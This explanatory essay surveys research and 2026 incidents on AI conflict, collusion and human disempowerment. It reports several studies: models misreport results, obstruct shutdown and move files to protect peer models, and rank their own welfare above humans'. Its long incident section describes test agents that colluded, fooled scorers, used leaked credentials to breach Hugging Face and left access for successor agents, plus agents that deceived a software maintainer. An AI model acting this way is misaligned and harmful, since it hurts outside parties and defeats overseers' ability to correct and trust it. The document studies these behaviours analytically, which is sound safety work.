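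The hardest question for Davidson is whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, Kulveit argues, human officials would end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

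Honest advice might not be enough either. One defender of the argument imagines an AI telling an official that humans are gradually losing power and the government needs massive reform, but that it can't help anyone destabilize the government because that would be illegal. One of the paper's co-authors makes a similar point about business. A chief executive who learns that the company is doing harm can close a department, but that achieves little if every competitor is doing the same harm. The critic with the gold statues was not convinced, and wondered why the world was so prosperous if people were that bad at coordinating.

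Davidson also tried to build the best version of the argument himself. In his version, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and anyone who insists on something better falls behind. In the end, without any AI ever trying to seize power, each one gives its owner a little of what it produces and diverts more than 99% to worthless aims of its own.

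Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it less worrying than AI that seeks power or humans who use AI to seize it. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years. He doubts that it would, because millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, could work on the problem. He also suggests leaving much of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better. But waiting is risky, because each year could also leave people with less power to fix them.

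### What researchers can observe so far

Nobody has observed a society go through the whole process, but an early sign might be a change in how people work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Suppose such a team writes faster than an unaided human, but its reports express different values than the humans would have expressed alone. If the team wins the contracts, work can drift away from human values while every worker still has a job, so employment figures wouldn't show the change.

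*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In its flowchart, capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Davidson's capital income and the token tax are both meant to prevent the last step. The chart helps show where people could intervene, but it doesn't establish how likely each step is.

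*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Frontier AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors who expect to find customers. Mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt any of these while people still had the power to change course. The firms in Critch's scenario avoid much of this problem, though, because they keep people well supplied and trade mostly with one another.

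### How far the ant comparison fits

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful say, to 1, where they have a strong one. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. The paper adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to this, which seems right, since people depend on electricity without being controlled by it.

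When a crew plans a motorway, nothing that ants want affects the route. Humans would end up in much the same position in either account. Firms and governments would act the same way whatever people wanted, and people would live well or badly depending on whether those actions happened to suit them.

Humans would reach that position very differently from ants. In these accounts, AI systems need only be cheaper or faster than people at most kinds of work, and each one might be trying to help its user. No superior mind has to be indifferent to humans. Unlike ants at a construction site, people would start out as owners and voters, and would agree to many of the steps that made them lose their influence.

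If the engineer in Hawking's example cared about ants, the anthill would probably be safe. Christiano and Davidson similarly think AI that really served its owners would prevent most of the danger here. Critch and Kulveit think a second problem would remain, and Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the two problems separately in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He argues that even after solving alignment, people would have to find a stable way to keep control of machines that were increasingly better than them at almost everything.

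Another writer compares that situation to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the humans sincerely represent some of the monkeys, but others care about other things. The representatives might persuade the other humans to leave the forest alone, but the monkeys couldn't check the terms of the agreement or do anything if the humans later changed their minds.

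## Experiments with AI agents facing one another

Researchers can put current language models in charge of imaginary countries, purchases and performance reviews, and record what the models do. The results give some evidence about whether AI systems would compromise with a rival, prefer dealing with other AIs, or cover for one another, though nobody can observe how a superintelligence would treat humans or other AI systems.

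### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two countries had better technology. The other had stronger conventional forces and a leader with a taste for risk. A turn went like this:

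1. Each model assesses the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicts what the opponent will do next.
3. It announces what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which can be different.
4. Both sides' actions take effect together, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was changed knew about it.

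Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. This is how often each model reached three levels of escalation:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

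Each model commanded a side only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single game changes these figures by about 7 points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated the less extreme nuclear action it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times, or about 7% of the time. That would leave little room for the bargains in Fearon's model. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game had a winner and a loser, so a concession mostly helped the other side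 win.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against rivals without a deadline but won six of eight with one. On Payne's scale, where all-out war is 1,000, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900. The open-ended games alone would have made it look nearly harmless. With a deadline, it faced certain defeat if it waited, like the declining power in Fearon's model. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because no crisis was played both with and without a deadline.

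The models also misjudged each other, which is one of Fearon's main reasons for war. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with a turn to go. GPT-5.2 had recently failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude was also hard to predict. When little was at stake, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels of escalation it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

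Payne's tournament had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more careful in the same game. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That makes it less likely that any player of a war game would be as aggressive as the models. The models' behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis.

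The main weakness of Payne's study as evidence about AI-to-AI conflict is that the models played human leaders defending human countries, and they learned how such leaders behave from human writing about the Cold War. The study is therefore better evidence about AI as an adviser to governments than about AI systems fighting over their own goals. It also gives little support to the idea that the models are indifferent to people. GPT-5.2 kept raising ethical concerns and described one nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets", but it still launched the attack.

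### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that Salib and Goldstein use to model relations between humans and AI. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that turned on it. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile players. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents.

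Payne sees striking parallels with the nuclear games, although those used a newer generation of models. The parallel is weakest for GPT-5.2, which was restrained only until time ran short. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games, so the models' training data almost certainly included a lot of advice on how to play it.

How the cooperative models fared probably matters more for a multipolar world than any one model's temperament. Companies or armies that kept whichever AI systems beat their rivals could end up selecting for ruthlessness without wanting it, much as the firms in Critch's story end up without human workers. But this depends on the opponents, since cooperation is disastrous only when enough of them exploit it.

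### A shared taste for machine-written text

AI systems could also exclude humans without fighting anyone, by preferring to do business with one another. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which economists send employers identical applications under different names to see whether the name matters. The researchers showed a model two descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a language model, and asked it to choose. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote the argument about gradual disempowerment.

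The published version covers 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both wrote the descriptions and made the choices. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For products, the models picked GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked it 36% of the time.

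The result for scientific papers is less clear. In the first version of the study, human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them about 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may just have written better ones. The judges were research assistants, and people spending their own money might choose differently.

Many models have a habit of choosing whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. To deal with this, Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. The habit can still hide a preference. Suppose a model automatically takes the first text 80% of the time, and in the other 20% it picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. The machine-written text then wins:

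0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A strong preference of 90% would look like a weak one of 58%.

Żatuchin also tested whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. For products, models chose their own text over human text 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over human text 77.5% of the time. Over all the data, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points but could have missed one of 2 or 3. The results therefore show a shared preference for model-written text, but no sign that models favour their own. Familiarity might explain the shared preference, since other research Żatuchin cites finds that models rate predictable text more highly, whoever wrote it.

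This preference for AI-written descriptions could do economic harm. If AI agents did most of the buying, sellers who wrote their own descriptions would lose business, and they would have to pay for a good model to compete. But using the model would remove their disadvantage, which wouldn't happen if the AI disliked or ignored humans as such. The models were choosing on behalf of a human client, and the experiment didn't measure whether they cared what happened to the client or the seller.

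### Trading human welfare against AI welfare

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked more directly at what models value. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them answer "A" or "B". From the answers, they worked out a utility for each outcome, which measures how much the model appears to value it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², so the chance that a model prefers x to another outcome y is:

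P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% when x is worth much more than y. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's answers, the model's preferences are consistent. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled.

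To find out how a model trades one thing for another, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities and fitted this curve:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a model's utility for saving N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for two countries but b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, one life in the first country is worth ten in the second. "Utility Engineering" reports roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with Japan as the first country and the United States as the second. By the same method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

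These results are disturbing if they reflect how GPT-4o would act, but they imply that it gives human wellbeing some weight, though less than its own. An AI indifferent to humans would have no exchange rate, because no number of human lives would be worth giving anything up for. Far less weight than GPT-4o's answers imply could be enough for an AI to spare humanity, according to Christiano's argument about what an AI would have to give up to do so. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models generally valued coercive power less, though with exceptions, and that they were more opposed to changes in their own values.

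### Do these preferences mean anything?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the models had no option to rate two outcomes as equally good. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives saved in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, as in *Utility Engineering*, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with one. The 24 models tested in *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their preferences when they had that option.

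Forcing a choice can therefore make a very slight leaning look like a firm ranking. But the neutral answer may not reflect a model's actual preference, because companies train models not to rank nationalities, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked outright. Khan and colleagues didn't compare humans with AIs, so they cast doubt on the method without directly testing the most worrying result.

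A better test is whether a model acts on its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models and found them very consistent. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Some outcomes ranked high in that model's preferences and others low. If the preferences motivated the models, the models should have written better for the outcomes they preferred.

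The models wrote entries of about the same quality whether the promised outcome was better or worse. In 8,400 comparisons, judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the better one 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The judges, also language models, could detect real differences in quality, since entries written under instructions that simply urged the models to do their best won 76.8% of the time. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the models weren't ignoring the promised outcomes altogether.

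This is a strong reason not to treat consistent answers as goals. Preferences could still affect other behaviour, such as the advice a model gives or which tasks it refuses. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't offer the models anything for themselves or for other AIs.

An experiment that did compare humans with AIs was more reassuring. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, where giving one more meant giving the other less. When everyone was an AI, the agents favoured their own group, as people do in similar experiments. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared.

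The agents treated humans better than AIs outside their own group. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans that takes effect only when they believe they are dealing with humans. But the points were worth nothing, and the human group existed only in the description. The restraint might therefore be weaker in a company where an agent had a real objective and saw its customers only as rows in a database.

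### Whether models protect one another

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would disobey their instructions in order to protect another model. The tested model had to evaluate a second model or manage a server that held the second model's files. If the tested model followed its instructions, the second model would be shut down or lost. The test also included a record of how well the two had worked together.

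All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, protected each other without being told to. They misreported results, interfered with the shutdown or moved the other model's files without permission. In some conditions, they protected the other model up to 99% of the time. Protection was stronger when the other model had been cooperative, but they also protected models they recognized as uncooperative.

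Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers on possible causes, including "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and "something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm would lead models to protect people as well, whereas AI solidarity might lead them to side with other AIs against people, as some writers fear.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently tried to tell the two apart by replacing the second model with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation, keeping everything else the same. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human, which counts against solidarity as the main cause. But with 50 runs per condition according to the text (a table gives 100), the experiment could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. The models also never had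 to choose between the human and the AI. A model might protect either when it can, yet favour the AI when it can save only one.

The replication confirmed the general pattern in five models but not the size of the effect. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. In both studies a language model graded many of the transcripts, which adds some uncertainty. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

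A reviewer that passes a failing model, whether out of kindness or loyalty, would be a problem for people who want AI systems to supervise one another. Drexler's plan to prevent collusion, for example, depends on some systems finding flaws in what others propose. The case for playing misaligned AIs off against each other also looks weaker if models are reluctant to report one another even when they have nothing to gain from silence. However, these tests didn't involve any bargain between the models, so they are weak evidence that AIs could organize a conspiracy.

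### From current models to a superintelligence

These experiments would reveal something about a superintelligence if its behaviour came from the same source as these agents' behaviour, which is possible. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, and suspect that this is because the models learn from much the same text. If future systems learn from that text too, they might keep some of the tendencies of current models. AIs with similar preferences would also have less to fight about and could cooperate more easily, whether or not humans benefited.

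But the agents' behaviour has so far been too unstable to be a good basis for predicting how systems that haven't been built yet would act. A deadline turned GPT-5.2 from the most passive player into one of the most dangerous. GPT-4o stopped ranking nationalities when it was given a neutral option, and agents stopped showing favouritism when they were given a sentence about who was in the other group. When Potter and colleagues reran their tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, they got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

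Greater capability doesn't change all of these tendencies in the same direction either. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their peers more than larger ones did. Longer reasoning increased this protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2. A superintelligence would be far outside the range of systems anyone has tested, and there is no consistent trend to extrapolate to it.

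The lack of real stakes could make the results misleading in either direction. A model may launch missiles because that seems to fit a story about a nuclear crisis, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. More runs would not fix either problem. Incidents on live systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are better evidence of how models act when the stakes are real, though researchers have less control over the conditions.

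None of these experiments measured how much two competing AIs would give up to spare human bystanders, which is what the stronger version of the ant comparison is about. Researchers could test this fairly easily with current models by having two agents compete for a resource in a simulation where their fighting harms bystanders. They could vary the harm and how much the agents must give up to avoid it. They could then estimate whether current models give humans enough weight to prevent a war like the one between A and B, and whether they still do when they are losing and a deadline is approaching.

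## The Hugging Face incident and other losses of control in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and hadn't asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Unlike the models in Payne's war games, which launched only simulated missiles, these agents broke into a real company's computers. They wrote down much of their reasoning, so investigators could look for their motives.

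OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on August 26. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members had spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### How the attack unfolded

The test was called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with hacking.

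About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Events went roughly like this:

- July 8: An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents, and asked them for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages.
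- July 9: The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. A newer agent took over the first one's notes and began assigning others to projects for fooling the scorer.
- July 10: One agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts, which someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them.
- July 11: Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join in.
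- July 12: By early morning, agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. At about 1:30, many agents stopped running at once, including all the main organizers of the attack. METR doesn't know why.
- July 13: Hugging Face locked out the agents that were left.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some private data.

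The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a model would check how they had obtained their flags. They attacked a company largely because of this belief. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they had calculated on the first night.

### What the agents were after

At first, people thought the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported this in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Either way,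 the agents wanted to pass the test, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

These counts are rough. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report has a note wherever OpenAI removed something important to the conclusions.

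Training probably contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for exceeding the limits of its tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time, and received its reward. This sort of probing became more common as a training run went on. The records support Soares's claim that training can instil habits nobody asked for, at least when the habit is ignoring a task's limits.

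### Missed warnings and the shutdown

The agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In one training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Others came across such notes and started writing their own. In late June, agents took administrator control of the internal service that held the messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

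On July 4, the agents generated so much traffic that the service crashed. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

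Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, and a day later found evidence that its agents might be the attackers.

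OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut off most of its research systems' internet access. By July 23, it believed it had shut down every job that used models from the research model's family, though it found and shut down one more version on July 29. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations over six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

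The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and in all four it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
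- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, it stopped.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day the review began. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the break-ins also led to a temporary halt in training.

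### Deception in a British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

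In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

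The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the companies' models were. This is hard to believe of the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had said anything. AISI also has no models to sell, so it would not share that motive.

### Disregard for people's interests

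The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server, and another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. METR searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One considered reporting exposed login details but decided that this wasn't its task.

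A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the agent didn't send it.

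An agent with a settled indifference to humans would have held back only to avoid failing or getting caught. These agents sometimes gave ethical reasons for holding back, so they seem to have given people's interests some weight, but usually less than they gave to passing a test. In this they resemble Sutskever's animal-loving road builders. But the reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones. The harm was also to a company's data and security, so it is weak evidence of what the agents would have done if lives had been at stake.

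The Anthropic cases are harder to interpret, because the models had good reason at first to think that nobody real was involved. Opus 4.7 no longer had that excuse once it recognized that the company was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5's argument from the date suggests that it was looking for a justification to continue, which an agent that cared nothing for people wouldn't have needed. Anthropic points out that only the newest of the three models stopped, which might mean that newer models behave better. But the three situations differed, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident.

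Christiano noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't treat humans as obstacles. AISI's worst case is the most troubling of these on this point, because an agent in its test picked out a particular person who stood between it and its goal and tried to deceive them. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Goals that outlast a task

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" in any of its cases. AISI also thinks its agents were trying to complete the challenge they were given. The Hugging Face attack is less clear-cut, because many of the agents worked for one another as well as for themselves.

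Some of their experiments could only help other agents, because the agent that ran one would finish and stop running before it could use the result. Other experiments would almost certainly make the agent fail its own task. Organizers looked for agents that had little time left and pressured them to volunteer. One volunteer got permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget, but decided that its chances were probably close to zero and agreed to the sacrifice.

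Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when they were given a tool for it, and it believes the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool. This aim went beyond each agent's own task, but not very far, because nearly all the agents were trying to get a passing result from the same test. Neither investigation describes an agent that wanted anything after the test ended.

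The agents' work outlasted them, though. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with more time. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of an OpenAI service. An agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A series of short-lived agents can therefore keep a project going even if none of them has a lasting goal. Anyone who limits AI systems to brief, narrow tasks for safety would also have to clear up what each system leaves behind.

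### More collusion than war

The agents sometimes interfered with one another's work. Some ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and one suspected that a "reckless or malign" agent (in METR's paraphrase) had overwritten its work. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, a few agents started signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. One considered keeping a discovery to itself for a while so that the other agents wouldn't spoil it. These disputes are much smaller than the wars that Fearon's model describes.

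The agents had little reason to fight. Most were copies of one model facing the same obstacle, and one agent could pass without making another fail. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence of how AI systems would act if they were competing for something only one could have.

The incident is much better evidence about collusion. The agents needed no contract or threat of punishment to work together. METR found only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The incident was also close to the worst case for Drexler's plan to prevent collusion, since the agents had mostly the same training and had found a way to talk. It therefore gives his advice some support, but it doesn't establish that AI systems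 from rival companies would cooperate as readily.

### Whether people could stop them

AISI and Hugging Face both stopped the agents they caught. AISI ended its runs within about an hour of the first alert. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait, and one told the others not to bother trying. Anthropic found its break-ins only in the records of past runs, so it could not step in. The one model that broke off its attack did so on its own. People could still shut down all of these agents, so the events were losses of control only in the looser sense that AI systems acted outside the limits people had set.

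People often took much longer to notice the agents than to stop them. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after Hugging Face ended it. Anthropic discovered its first break-in about three months after it happened, and the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Luck may also have helped. The agents organizing the Hugging Face attack were still working when they suddenly stopped running on July 12, and METR can't say whether they would otherwise have succeeded.

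The comparison with ants fails here for current systems because people can switch them off, which ants can't do to a construction crew. That advantage depends on people noticing in time, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from them. METR found that most of the agents' deception targeted the automated scorer and automated security checks. The agents disguised some of what they sent to Hugging Face, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by humans.

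### Early signs or failures of testing

There is a good case that these events are early signs of the larger danger. As instrumental convergence would predict, 66 of the 100 agents that METR sampled showed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure. Some had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and just expected to find something useful there. Self-protection, which Omohundro also predicted, is less apparent, since many agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. But in theory an agent protects itself only as a means to its goals, and these agents thought they could do more for the group by taking the risk.

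The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. AISI says it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that led the models astray. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of its level in research tests.

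Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given its models false information about where they were, and it believes clearer instructions would probably have kept them off the internet. AISI concedes that it never told its agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

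In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report*, bad test design mostly explains the agents' opportunity to do harm, not their propensity to do it. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Agents also face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. The agent that left a note in May was only trying to get a missing file, and ordinary users will often ask for things that an agent can't get. OpenAI's experiments suggest that it can greatly reduce the danger in its products, but somebody has to remember to apply the same precautions everywhere else, including in research.

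Nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told METR that its own researchers can't use it either. That is a sensible precaution, but while it lasts, nobody can test whether the model would have stopped before hurting someone.

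## How experts rate these scenarios and what they study

Because there has never been an AI catastrophe, researchers can't estimate the chance of one from past cases and have asked experts instead. No published survey appears to have asked about a war between AI systems in which humans are bystanders, so anyone who calls that scenario improbable is relying on their own judgment or on answers to other questions.

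### What experts think the chances are

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take very seriously. Experts' numerical estimates vary just as widely.

AI Impacts, which published Grace's article on trading with ants, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues (IT Brew, 2024). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 specialists about 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and compared the answers with earlier forecasting tournaments. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gave his own estimate in September 2026.

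| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Human extinction, or disempowerment as severe and permanent | No deadline | 5% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | This century | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments | Catastrophe caused by AI, strictly defined | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals | 2025 to 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with practical countermeasures |
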